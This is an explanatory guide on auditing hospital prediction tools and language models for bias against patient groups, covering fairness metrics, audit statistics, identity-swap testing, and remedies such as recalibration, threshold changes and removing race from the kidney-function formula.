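Declining a product can also harm patients. If the current method is unaided judgement or an old paper score, it may miss more patients than the new tool and treat groups just as unequally, without anyone having measured it. The committee should therefore compare the product with current practice as well as with an ideal one, and tell the vendor which missing information would change its decision. When a record-software company adds a predictive feature to a product the hospital already owns, the hospital may have no purchase to refuse, but it can leave the feature switched off until the vendor answers.

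## Testing a tool for bias on the organisation's own patients

Even full answers from a vendor describe how its tool performed on other hospitals' patients. A hospital can check how the tool performs on its own patients by running a subgroup audit, which compares performance across patient groups. The audit uses the tool's scores, the patients' later health and a record of which groups each patient belongs to, so a hospital can audit any tool if the contract lets it export the scores.

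### The steps of an audit

The audit team begins by writing down the decision that the tool informs. For a ward alert, the team might write, "When a patient scores above 60, the system pages the rapid-response nurse, who sees the patient within 15 minutes." The team then compares groups at that threshold, because a tool can rank patients equally well overall in two groups and still perform differently at the score where staff act. The description also shows which errors harm patients, since a patient the alert misses goes without the nurse's visit, while a false alarm mostly takes up some of the nurse's time.

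The team then asks whether the tool's label is the outcome that matters to patients. If it is not, as with the care-management score that predicted cost, the audit has to measure a different outcome. Sometimes an audit needs more than one. An audit of a deterioration alert, for example, could use both transfer to intensive care and death, because transfers are common enough to count but depend on staff decisions, while deaths are rarer but depend less on judgement.

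In the United States, the legally protected characteristics are the obvious basis for choosing groups, and a hospital may want to add language. But each extra comparison makes it more likely that a gap will appear by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, about one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. It is better to name a few main comparisons in advance, each for a reason, such as comparing patients by race because the tool uses oximeter readings, which can be less accurate on darker skin. Any other gap should be checked on new data before it is treated as real.

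Before anyone sees the results, the committee should also set the largest gap it will accept. Once the results are known, people will argue for whatever limit supports the decision they already want, whether that means accepting a gap of 8 points or rejecting one of 3.

Ideally the tool then runs silently, scoring real patients as they arrive without sending alerts to clinical staff. Duke Health requires such a stage, which Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) describe in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. Alerts are withheld because they can change the outcomes used to judge the tool. If a nurse responds to an alert and prevents a transfer to intensive care, the record will contain a flagged patient who never deteriorated, which looks like a false alarm. And if staff respond faster to alerts about one group, that group will appear to have more false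 alarms for a reason unrelated to the tool's accuracy. If the tool is already in use, the hospital can apply it to stored records from before the launch. A silent stage needs an end date because patients meanwhile go without a tool that might help them.

The way the team counts results can hide a gap between groups. An alert may produce a new score every 15 minutes, so the team should count patients or stays rather than individual scores. Otherwise, a few people with long stays will dominate the result. The team should count a patient as missed if the alert comes after they reach intensive care, or if they deteriorate without ever getting a score. If the tool produces no score when a laboratory result is missing, and one group gets fewer tests, leaving out unscored patients would hide failures that affect that group most.

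### Four measures and an example

The team calculates each of these measures separately for each group:

| Measure | Formula | What it tells the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Flagged patients with the outcome ÷ all patients with the outcome | How many of the patients who deteriorate the tool catches |
| False positive rate | Flagged patients without the outcome ÷ all patients without the outcome | How many of the patients who stay well set off an alarm |
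| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Flagged patients with the outcome ÷ all flagged patients | How many alarms are real |
| Calibration | Observed rate of the outcome among patients with a given predicted risk, compared with that risk | Whether a predicted 10% means 10% in each group |

Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration alert silently for a year and gets these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
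|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Patients who deteriorated | 800 (8%) | 200 (5%) |
| Of these, flagged | 560 | 110 |
| All flagged patients | 2,800 | 550 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 24.3% | 11.6% |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |

The alert missed 45% of the deteriorating patients in group B and 30% in group A. At group A's sensitivity, it would have caught 140 patients in group B instead of 110, a difference of 30 people a year. A vendor that reported only PPV would not reveal this gap, and could truthfully say that its alarms were equally reliable for both groups.

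### Why the measures cannot all be equal

An equation connects three of these measures to the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome. Call the base rate *p*. The tool correctly flags a share of the group equal to *p* times its sensitivity. With a PPV of 20%, each correct alarm comes with four false ones, because (1 − PPV)/PPV is 4. Dividing the false alarms by the share of patients who stay well, 1 − *p*, gives:

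False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Group A's false positive rate is 0.08/0.92 × 4 × 0.70, or 24.3%. If a better version of the alert raised group B's sensitivity to 70% and kept its PPV at 20%, group B's false positive rate would become 0.05/0.95 × 4 × 0.70, or 14.7%. That would still be well below group A's, and no further work on the model could close the gap while sensitivity and PPV stayed equal across the groups. All three measures can match only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool raises no false alarms.

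*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The vendor replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal PPV had to have unequal error rates.

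A related proof covers scores without a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. If a score is calibrated, its average across a group equals the group's base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of patients who deteriorate and *y* the average score of those who stay well, with the same values in both groups. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Unless *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means perfect prediction, only one *p* satisfies this equation for given values of *x* and *y*, so the two groups must have the same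 base rate. The paper also proves that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Adjusting a shared threshold does not help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer misses. So some of group B's lower sensitivity may come from its lower base rate, even if the alert is well calibrated. The 30 patients are just as ill whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy will work.

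These results show that no tool can pass every fairness test, but it goes too far to conclude, as is sometimes done, that fairness is impossible. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a tool can have equal sensitivity and equal PPV across groups with different base rates, provided that its false positive rates are allowed to differ. For many hospital alerts that would be a good trade-off. Because no tool passes every test, a critic can nearly always find a measure on which a tool looks unfair, and a vendor can often find one on which it looks fine. This is a strong reason to choose the measure before seeing the numbers.

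### Matching the measure to the decision

The choice of metric depends on what happens to a flagged patient. Chouldechova analysed decisions in which a high score brings a harsher penalty, so the harm comes from false positives. In a hospital, a flag usually brings help, and the worst error is to miss someone. For an alert, the hospital should therefore mainly compare sensitivity at the threshold staff will use. It should also compare PPV, because nurses may learn to ignore alarms about one group if nearly all of them are false. If a flag leads to something unwelcome, as when doctors withhold pain relief from patients whom a score marks as likely to misuse opioids, the hospital should compare false positive rates first.

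When a programme has a fixed number of places, giving a place to one patient takes it from another. The hospital therefore needs to know whether patients in different groups with the same score are equally ill, which means checking calibration with health need as the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this by counting chronic conditions among Black and White patients at each score. The comparison should concentrate on patients near the cut-off, where a small change in score decides who gets in. PPV among everyone selected can mislead. As Chouldechova notes, a well-calibrated score can still have a different PPV in each group, because one group's selected patients may score far above the cut-off and another's just over it.

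The share of each group that gets a place is easy to calculate and can prompt useful questions. On its own, it is weak evidence of whether the tool is biased, because the share of people who need the programme may differ between groups.

### How much an audit can settle

An observed gap is an estimate, and the hospital needs to know how far chance could have moved it. For a difference in sensitivity, the usual 95% interval is:

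gap ± 1.96 × √[*s*A(1 − *s*A)/*n*A + *s*B(1 − *s*B)/*n*B]

Here *s* is a group's sensitivity and *n* is the number of its patients who deteriorated. In the example, the interval is 15 points plus or minus 7.6, or about 7 to 23. More than four-fifths of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from group B, so data on more group A patients would hardly narrow the interval. Its width depends mainly on how many people in the smaller group had the outcome. Group B has 4,000 patients, but only the 200 who deteriorated are used to calculate its sensitivity.

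If the committee had set a limit of 5 points, the whole interval would lie beyond it and the alert would fail the test. The committee could then correct, restrict or withdraw the alert.

In a hospital a tenth the size with the same rates, the alert would flag 56 of the 80 patients who deteriorated in group A and 11 of the 20 in group B. The gap is still 15 points, but the interval runs from about −9 to 39. (A formula better suited to small numbers gives −7 to 38.) The audit cannot show whether the alert serves group B slightly better than group A or misses most of group B's patients who deteriorate.

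The worst response would be to report "no significant difference" and treat the audit as complete. The tool fails if the whole interval lies beyond the limit and passes if the whole interval lies within it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. To show that a gap is under 5 points when sensitivity is around 70% and the observed gap is zero, a hospital would need about 400 deteriorating patients in group B and 1,600 in group A. Even the larger hospital in the example could not collect that many cases in a year. If a committee picks a very strict limit, few tools will ever pass on local evidence alone.

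One option for the small hospital is to pool data with others that use the same version of the product. Five hospitals of its size with the same rates would together have an interval of about 4 to 26 points, enough to establish that a gap exists. They should calculate the gap within each hospital and then average the results, because adding up the raw counts can create a false gap. If a hospital with mostly group A patients uses a lower threshold than the others, the combined figures will show better sensitivity for group A even if sensitivity is the same for both groups within every hospital.

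Five years of data from one hospital would include as many patients as one year of data from five hospitals. But vendors change their products during that time, and results averaged over several versions don't show how any one of them performs. If the vendor permits it, the hospital can instead run the current version on its old records.

When neither is possible, the hospital has to rely on outside evidence. Wong and colleagues' audit of Epic's second sepsis model is useful to a small hospital that runs the same version on similar patients. The hospital can also use what is known about the tool's inputs, since oximeters misread dark skin in small hospitals as much as in large ones. Staff can also read the charts of the nine group B patients whom the alert missed. Nine charts are too few to establish rates, but they may reveal a cause, such as a missing laboratory result, that would affect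 later patients too. If the committee still can't answer the question, it should record it as unresolved and set a date to look again.

### Missing and wrong records of race and disability

These tests assume that the hospital knows which group each patient belongs to, and often it doesn't. A clerk may have guessed a patient's race years ago, or an unconscious patient may have arrived with nobody to ask.

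Random mistakes in recording patients' groups make gaps look smaller. Suppose that in the larger hospital, 40 of group B's 200 deteriorating patients are recorded as group A, and 40 of group A's 800 are recorded as group B. The apparent sensitivities would be about 69% and 58%, so a true gap of 15 points would look like 11. Non-random mistakes can make the gap look larger or smaller, so a hospital should check a sample of its records against what patients say about themselves.

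Patients with no recorded race should have their own row in the results. Dropping them is risky because they may differ from other patients, for example by being sicker on arrival. The team can also calculate how much they could change the result. If 40 more patients of unknown race had deteriorated and the alert had flagged 20 of them, the gap could be from 9 to 21 points, before allowing for chance, depending on which group the flagged and missed patients belonged to. The conclusion still holds in this example, but it might not with several hundred patients of unknown race.

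Race may be the wrong variable even when it is recorded correctly. For an oximeter, the relevant variable is skin tone, which varies a great deal among people who share a racial category. Averaging results across a broad category such as "Asian" can also hide a problem that affects only some of the people in it.

Bias against disabled patients is harder to test for, because many record systems have no reliable field for disability. Diagnosis codes list conditions, but two people with multiple sclerosis may have very different abilities. The US Census Bureau asks about difficulty with hearing, seeing, thinking, walking, self-care and living independently, and a hospital could add similar questions to registration. Collecting enough answers would take a year or more. Meanwhile, the hospital can start with people it can identify, such as those who have asked for a sign-language interpreter,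 as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of all disabled patients.

### Small groups that intersect

A tool can look acceptable for women as a group and for Black patients as a group and still fail Black women. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an example from outside medicine, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate was below 1% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

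Hospitals rarely have enough patients to check every combination of characteristics. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 groups. Even if 1,000 patients deteriorated, a group that made up 2% of them would have only 20, too few for a reliable estimate. It is more practical to choose a few combinations for clinical reasons and pool data for those. A statistician can also use a multilevel model, which avoids extreme estimates for very small groups by moving them towards the average of similar groups. This adjustment can hide a real problem in a group that differs from the others, so the report should also give the raw counts. Merging all the small groups into "other" usually produces an average that doesn't accurately describe any of them.

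### Outcomes that the hospital records unequally

Auditors treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but records may be less complete for some groups, as in some of the development studies that Obra and colleagues surveyed. Patients who move or change doctors often have records scattered across several systems. A hospital's audit may count someone who goes home, collapses and dies in another hospital as a patient who stayed well.

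This error tends to make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose another 50 patients in group B became just as ill as the 200 recorded, but staff did not recognise it and the patients recovered on the ward without a transfer. The alert uses much of the same information as the staff, so it probably missed most of these patients too. If it flagged 10 of them, its true sensitivity in group B was 48% (120 of 250), not the 55% found in the audit. Group B's true base rate would also be higher than the recorded 5%, so part of the apparent conflict between fairness measures would come from poor records.

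Collecting more data of the same kind will not fix this. A hospital can add outcomes that depend less on staff noticing a problem, such as cardiac arrest, and link its records to death registers. It can also have clinicians review a random sample of patients from each group whom neither the staff nor the tool identified. The reviewers would not be told each patient's group or score. This review is slow, but it is the only step here that can find patients missed by both the staff and the tool.

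### Testing language models by changing the patient's identity

A hospital can also test a language model by giving it the same case several times, changing only the description of the patient, for example from "a 38-year-old White man" to "a 38-year-old Black woman", and comparing the answers. This identity-swap test needs no real patients or data on outcomes, so the hospital can run it before launch. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that if the two cases are otherwise identical, the change of identity caused any difference in diagnosis, though the test cannot show why the model responded to it.

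Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic. The models more often sent patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients at roughly six to seven times the comparison rate. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests. Some disadvantaged groups were therefore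 offered less care, while others got extra attention that they did not need, which can also do harm.

Studies from 2026 used newer models, and their results are mixed. The clearest evidence of continuing bias concerns sex. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews made 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on real visits and swapped the patient's sex and first name within each pair. The five models changed the urgency rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and for Gemini 3 Flash the ratio was 1.34. Two models had ratios close to 1, and Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its ratings most often, gave the man the less urgent rating slightly more often. DeepSeek's ratings were still almost equally well calibrated against later hospital admission for women and men, so a hospital that relied on calibration alone would have missed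 the bias.

Race had much less effect in a test on pain, which US doctors have long undertreated in minority patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 combinations of model and settings. None of the 1,386 comparisons between a patient group and White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant after a weaker correction, within a single model, all favoured Black patients. The results for opioids were less precise, so small differences in who gets them remain possible.

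The results of two tests with images fall in between. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. Labels for race and sex shifted the recommendations systematically, but always by less than 6% of the distance between one category and the next. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were biased because 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups were significant. However, the study did not correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 11 significant results.

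The broad effect reported in 2025 does not appear consistently in newer models. Stating a patient's race now seems to change short, structured answers little or not at all, while sex still affects triage in some models. Social circumstances may matter more than race. In their review of other work, Young and Matthews describe a triage audit in which a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. These findings don't prove that newer models have improved, because the studies used different tasks, cues and models from those in the *Nature Medicine* paper. Many of the models in these studies were also small, cheap versions.

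### Running an identity-swap test in a hospital

A hospital should test the exact product it will use, with its own prompts and settings. In the pain study, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male patients ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and settings. One model recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than when run in compressed form on a local computer. A vendor's test of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another. Testing need not cost much, since the commercial services charged less than $15 for all the responses that Young and Matthews analysed.

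The tester has to know how often the model changes its answer to an identical prompt before attributing a change to the patient's identity. One small model in the pain study, Ministral 3, gave a different pain rating in 35% of such repeats. The tester should therefore run each version of a case several times and compare the rate of change after an identity swap with this background rate. The direction of the changes also matters. If a swap raises 5% of answers and lowers another 5%, the model is unstable but not biased. If nearly all the changes go one way, there is a problem even when few answers change.

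A test that uses only one name per group can mistake a reaction to that name for a bias about race. Another model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate almost everyone's pain higher than a White man's. When the researchers looked at the two White male names separately, they found that most of the difference came from "Greg Baker", while "Todd Walsh" got ratings like everybody else's. Even entering "Not stated" for race and sex, rather than leaving the fields out, changed some models' answers in a study by Saravi and colleagues.

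The case must also require the model to make its own judgement. In a pilot for the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Copied scores can't show whether a model's own ratings are biased. Testers must also remove cases in which sex properly affects the diagnosis, since a different answer for men and women may be medically correct.

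Testers should read the model's explanations as well as its decisions, because a clinician may act on a stereotype in an explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats stereotyped explanations as a separate risk from changed answers, since a model can give two patients the same diagnosis but use a stereotype to justify it for one of them.

The swap's main weakness is that it holds everything else in the case constant, whereas real notes about different groups differ in more than a label. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) therefore varied details that can stand in for social position, such as whether the patient lives near the hospital or over an hour away, and whether they usually go home or to a nursing facility after a hospital stay. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026)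 added one such phrase at a time and told the models to ignore non-clinical facts, so any resulting change in the urgency they assigned went against a direct instruction. However, some of these details can be medically relevant. A patient who left hospital last week may be at higher risk, so a clinician has to decide which changes in urgency are justified.

Even a thorough swap test cannot show whether a model's answers are right. A model that gives every patient the same bad advice will pass. A model may also summarise notes less accurately for patients who speak through an interpreter, because their notes are shorter or less clear, and changing the name in a tidy test case would not reveal this. To find these errors, the hospital has to compare the model's output with what happened to real patients in each group, as it would for any other tool.

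## Correcting, restricting or withdrawing a biased tool

A provider that finds a gap in a tool's performance between patient groups can usually change how staff use the tool, move the threshold or recalibrate the score without the vendor's help. Only the vendor can retrain the model or change the outcome it is trained to predict. If none of this works, the provider can restrict the tool to patients it serves well, or switch it off. The right choice depends mostly on what caused the gap. In the invented audit, the deterioration alert caught 70% of deteriorating patients in group A and 55% in group B. The team would start by reading the charts of the 90 group B patients the alert missed, to look for the cause.

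### Changing how staff use the tool

The quickest repair is to change how staff work and leave the software as it is. If many of the 90 patients had no recent blood test, the ward can order tests on a fixed schedule. If their oximeter readings were falsely normal, staff can check doubtful readings with an arterial blood sample. The hospital can also let any nurse or relative call the rapid-response nurse, whatever the score. This can help patients even when nobody knows why the alert missed them. But it takes staff time, and it fails if nurses miss the same patients the alert misses, or if only confident, English-speaking families use it.

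Sometimes much of the harm from a biased tool comes from a rigid rule about how to use its score. One US calculator estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean will give birth vaginally if she tries. Until 2021, it gave Black and Hispanic women scores 5 to 15 percentage points lower, on average, than White women with the same clinical factors. In *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) followed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites. One site's policy was to perform a caesarean if the score was below 63%. Elsewhere, some clinicians used the score only to start a discussion. One Black patient with a score of 12% gave birth vaginally after her obstetrician defended her choice to a colleague.

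Removing the cut-off would have given more women that choice without changing the formula. But the scores would still have been misleading, and some clinicians gave discouraging advice based on them without mentioning the calculator.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the hospital lowers the alert's threshold for group B until sensitivity reaches 70%, which would catch 30 more patients a year. The added alerts would be for patients with lower scores, so a smaller share of them would be true. If 8% are true, catching those 30 patients takes 375 more alerts (30 ÷ 0.08), of which 345 are false. The share of group B's alerts that are true would fall from 20% to 15%. The group's false positive rate would rise from 11.6% to 20.7%, which is still below group A's 24.3%.

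The committee first has to decide whether the hospital can spare the nursing time for an extra 375 alerts a year, or about one a day. At 20 minutes a visit, they would take 125 hours, or just over four hours for each additional patient identified. Not all of these patients would benefit. If an early visit improves the outcome for one in ten, three patients a year would do better. That may still be a good use of the time, unless the visits delay care for someone sicker.

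The committee should then look at the group A patients who score just above the present threshold. If about 8% of them deteriorate, the lower threshold for group B would give patients at similar risk similar care. If 12% of them deteriorate, the hospital would send the nurse to group B patients but not to some group A patients at higher risk.

It could also lower the threshold for everyone. Suppose this adds 1,200 alerts in group A, and 8% of those are true too:

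| Option | Extra alerts a year | Extra patients caught | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold | 0 | 0 | 70% | 55% |
| Lower it for group B only | 375 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Lower it for everyone | 1,575 | 126 | 82% | 70% |

The shared change catches the most patients and helps group B just as much, but it leaves a gap of 12 points and adds more than four alerts a day. A committee with enough nurses should probably prefer it, because catching 96 more patients matters more than narrowing the gap. A committee with too few nurses has to choose between the status quo and a separate threshold, and a separate threshold is legally risky if the groups are racial.

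The hospital should test whichever new threshold it chooses on new patients. With only 200 deteriorating patients in group B, a measured sensitivity of 70% is compatible with a true value from about 64% to 76%. Changing the threshold fails when the tool ranks a group's patients badly, because detecting each additional deteriorating patient then produces many false alarms. It also can't help more patients get into a programme that has a fixed number of places.

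### Recalibrating the score

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to match outcomes among the hospital's own patients. Suppose the tool predicts a 6% risk of deterioration for some group B patients, but 9% of them deteriorate. An analyst could multiply the odds of every group B prediction by 1.55, which turns 6% into 9% and 10% into about 15%. More group B patients would then cross the threshold.

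Recalibrating by group corrects scores that are consistently too low or too high for a group. It does not change the order of patients within the group, so it cannot help if the model confuses sick patients with well ones. Correcting scores that are too low has the same effect on who gets an alert as giving the group a lower threshold, and it raises the same legal question. If the hospital applies one correction to everybody and then flags the same number of patients as before, it will flag the same people.

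Recalibration takes little work for a hospital with an analyst and a few hundred recorded outcomes in each group. A small hospital may have too few outcomes and fit the correction to random variation. Recalibration can also worsen bias if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased. If staff overlook deterioration in group B, the score will appear too high for that group, and the analyst will lower it.

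### Asking the vendor to retrain the model

If a model was trained on the wrong label, the vendor has to retrain it. In the care-management algorithm, replacing cost as the label with an index of cost and health removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity* attributes that success to the developer's openness, which let the researchers examine the training data and work with the developer on a new label. Retraining can take months, requires a fresh audit and depends on the vendor's goodwill or the contract. It fails when no better label exists, or when the vendor has too few records from the group the model serves badly.

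If the label is sound, the vendor can make errors on under-represented patients count for more during training, or add a penalty for unequal results. In adversarial training, the vendor trains a second model to predict each patient's group from the first model's internal representations, and trains the first model to prevent this.

Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of methods for reducing algorithmic bias, selected from 11,579 records and published up to November 2022. Twenty-one studies changed the design of the algorithm: ten handled patient groups separately, five added a protected characteristic, four removed one and three changed the label (one study did two of these). Ten studies rebalanced or altered the training data, nine changed the training procedure, and eight corrected the finished model or its output, seven of them by recalibration.

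Thirty of the 35 studies reported success, including all those that altered the data or the training procedure. Three reported failure, and two of those had used recalibration. This does not show that recalibration is the weaker method, because each research team chose its own definition of success, none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter, and researchers are less likely to publish failures. The classification is also debatable, because the reviewers list Obermeyer and colleagues' paper among two studies with no observable effect, despite the 84% reduction.

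According to the review, forcing groups to have equal rates of positive predictions can make a model less accurate or create new gaps elsewhere. The review gives no overall figure for lost accuracy because the 35 studies measured performance too differently to compare. None of them tested its correction in live care. A hospital that buys a "debiased" model should therefore treat it as a new tool and first run it silently, without showing clinicians its predictions.

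### Restricting or withdrawing the tool

Restricting a tool makes sense when it works well for some patients and the others have a better alternative. A hospital might switch off an alert on the maternity ward if its developers trained it on patients who were not pregnant. But the excluded patients lose whatever benefit the tool gave them. Switching off the invented alert for group B would end the unequal service, but the hospital would lose warnings about 110 deteriorating patients a year, so this is justified only if the substitute would catch more deteriorating patients than the alert does.

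The same applies to complete withdrawal. Suppose the hospital replaced the alert with a paper score that catches 50% of deteriorating patients in both groups. This would close the gap between the groups, but detection would get worse in both. The hospital would catch 500 patients a year instead of 670, with ten fewer caught in group B.

A provider should withdraw a tool that affects care if any of these is true:

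- The substitute serves the disadvantaged group better and other patients at least as well.
- The tool's errors could cause serious harm, and nobody can put an effective correction in place by a fixed date.
- The label does not reflect what patients need, and the vendor will not change it.
- An update has changed the tool, and the provider can neither test the new version nor return to the old one.

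The second criterion still requires comparing the tool with whatever would replace it, because some tools prevent more harm than they cause even in the group they serve worst. Where the evidence is poor, the committee should give more weight to irreversible errors.

Withdrawal can be slow. CERCA, a New York City coalition of health systems, removed race adjustments from one of its three priority algorithms in its first two years. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) reports that five of the eight institutions that chose to work on lung function tests were still planning in 2024. During such delays, a provider should change how staff use the tool.

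### Removing race from the kidney formula

According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), more and more institutions and medical specialties are dropping tools that take race into account. The best-documented case is the formula used to estimate kidney function, in which a low result means poor function. Early studies found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than others with the same measured kidney function, and researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass without good evidence. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 1999 formula raised every Black patient's result by 21%. Its 2009 successor raised Black patients' results by 15.9%.

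There are two ways to take race out. One is to delete the multiplier and leave the rest of the formula alone. The other is to fit a new formula to data from all patients without telling it their race, which is how researchers produced the 2021 equation. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* writes it out:

eGFR = 142 × min(*C*/*k*, 1)^*a* × max(*C*/*k*, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age (× 1.012 for women)

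Here *C* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, *k* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and *a* is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The results below are for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.8:

| Formula | If he is Black | If he is not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 2021 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their kidney-function result falls to 20 or below. Under the 2009 formula, the Black man did not qualify, although a man who is not Black did with the same blood test. The 2021 equation puts both below 20, but it raises the second man's result, so his kidneys look slightly healthier than before.

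### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, required race-neutral calculations of kidney function from July 2022. This change did not restore waiting time to people already on the list who had joined late because of the old formula. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, in force since January 2023, requires hospitals to search the records of their Black candidates and backdate the waiting time of those who would have qualified earlier.

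Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effect among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 people had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly at first, then fell at the same pace. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney by the end of the study.

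The study compared rates before and after the policy, so something else that changed in early 2023 could have contributed to the difference. Donor kidneys are scarce, and moving some people up the list moves others down. A small loss spread over the much larger group of other candidates would be hard to detect.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had lost no time because they first learned of their kidney disease when their kidneys failed, but others had missing records. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 candidates gained time, up to 21 years, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. Nine had died before the centre assessed them. A hospital that withdraws a biased tool may need to trace the people the tool harmed, so it should keep the tool's past scores and inputs.

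### Who gained and who lost from the new formula

Kidney estimates affect many decisions besides transplants, and a lower result does not always help the patient. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* (Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan, 2022) estimated that the 2021 equation moved 1.0 million Black adults to a more severe stage of kidney disease and 4.5 million other adults to a less severe one. Specialist care may therefore come sooner for the Black patients and later for some of the others.

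Removing race from estimates of kidney function affects treatment with some drugs more than others. Doctors reduce the dose of some cancer drugs, or exclude patients from trials, when kidney function seems low. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients in early trials, in which removing race raised the number who would be ineligible or need a lower dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. However, the researchers deleted the race multiplier from the 2009 formula, which lowers results more than switching to the 2021 equation does. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* used the 2021 equation and found little effect on diabetes drugs for Black patients.

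Researchers also disagree about whether the old multiplier was inaccurate. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they would have reached the transplant threshold sooner without the multiplier. In an analysis of the same cohort, Zelnick had found that estimates were more accurate without race among patients whose measured kidney function was low. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* criticises selecting patients by measured function, because people selected for a low measurement tend to have estimates that are too high. The same pattern appeared among patients who were not Black. In that study, the formula with the multiplier showed no bias when patients were selected by their estimates instead.

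Other comparisons favour the new equation, including *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit*, which found it more accurate for both Black and White participants. The developers' own tests, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, were less favourable. The 2009 formula overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units and was nearly right for others. The new equation underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Deleting the multiplier from the 2009 formula would have underestimated Black participants' function by 7.1 units.

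Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old race-adjusted formula gave everyone the same recommendations for the same true kidney function, and that the new one will wrongly cancel millions of diagnoses. The stronger case for the change is that delay in reaching a transplant list does more harm than early referral, and that a single multiplier for all Black people was too crude to defend. But the new equation redistributed the error more than it removed it. When a decision depends on a few units, a doctor can measure cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, to make the estimate more accurate without using race.

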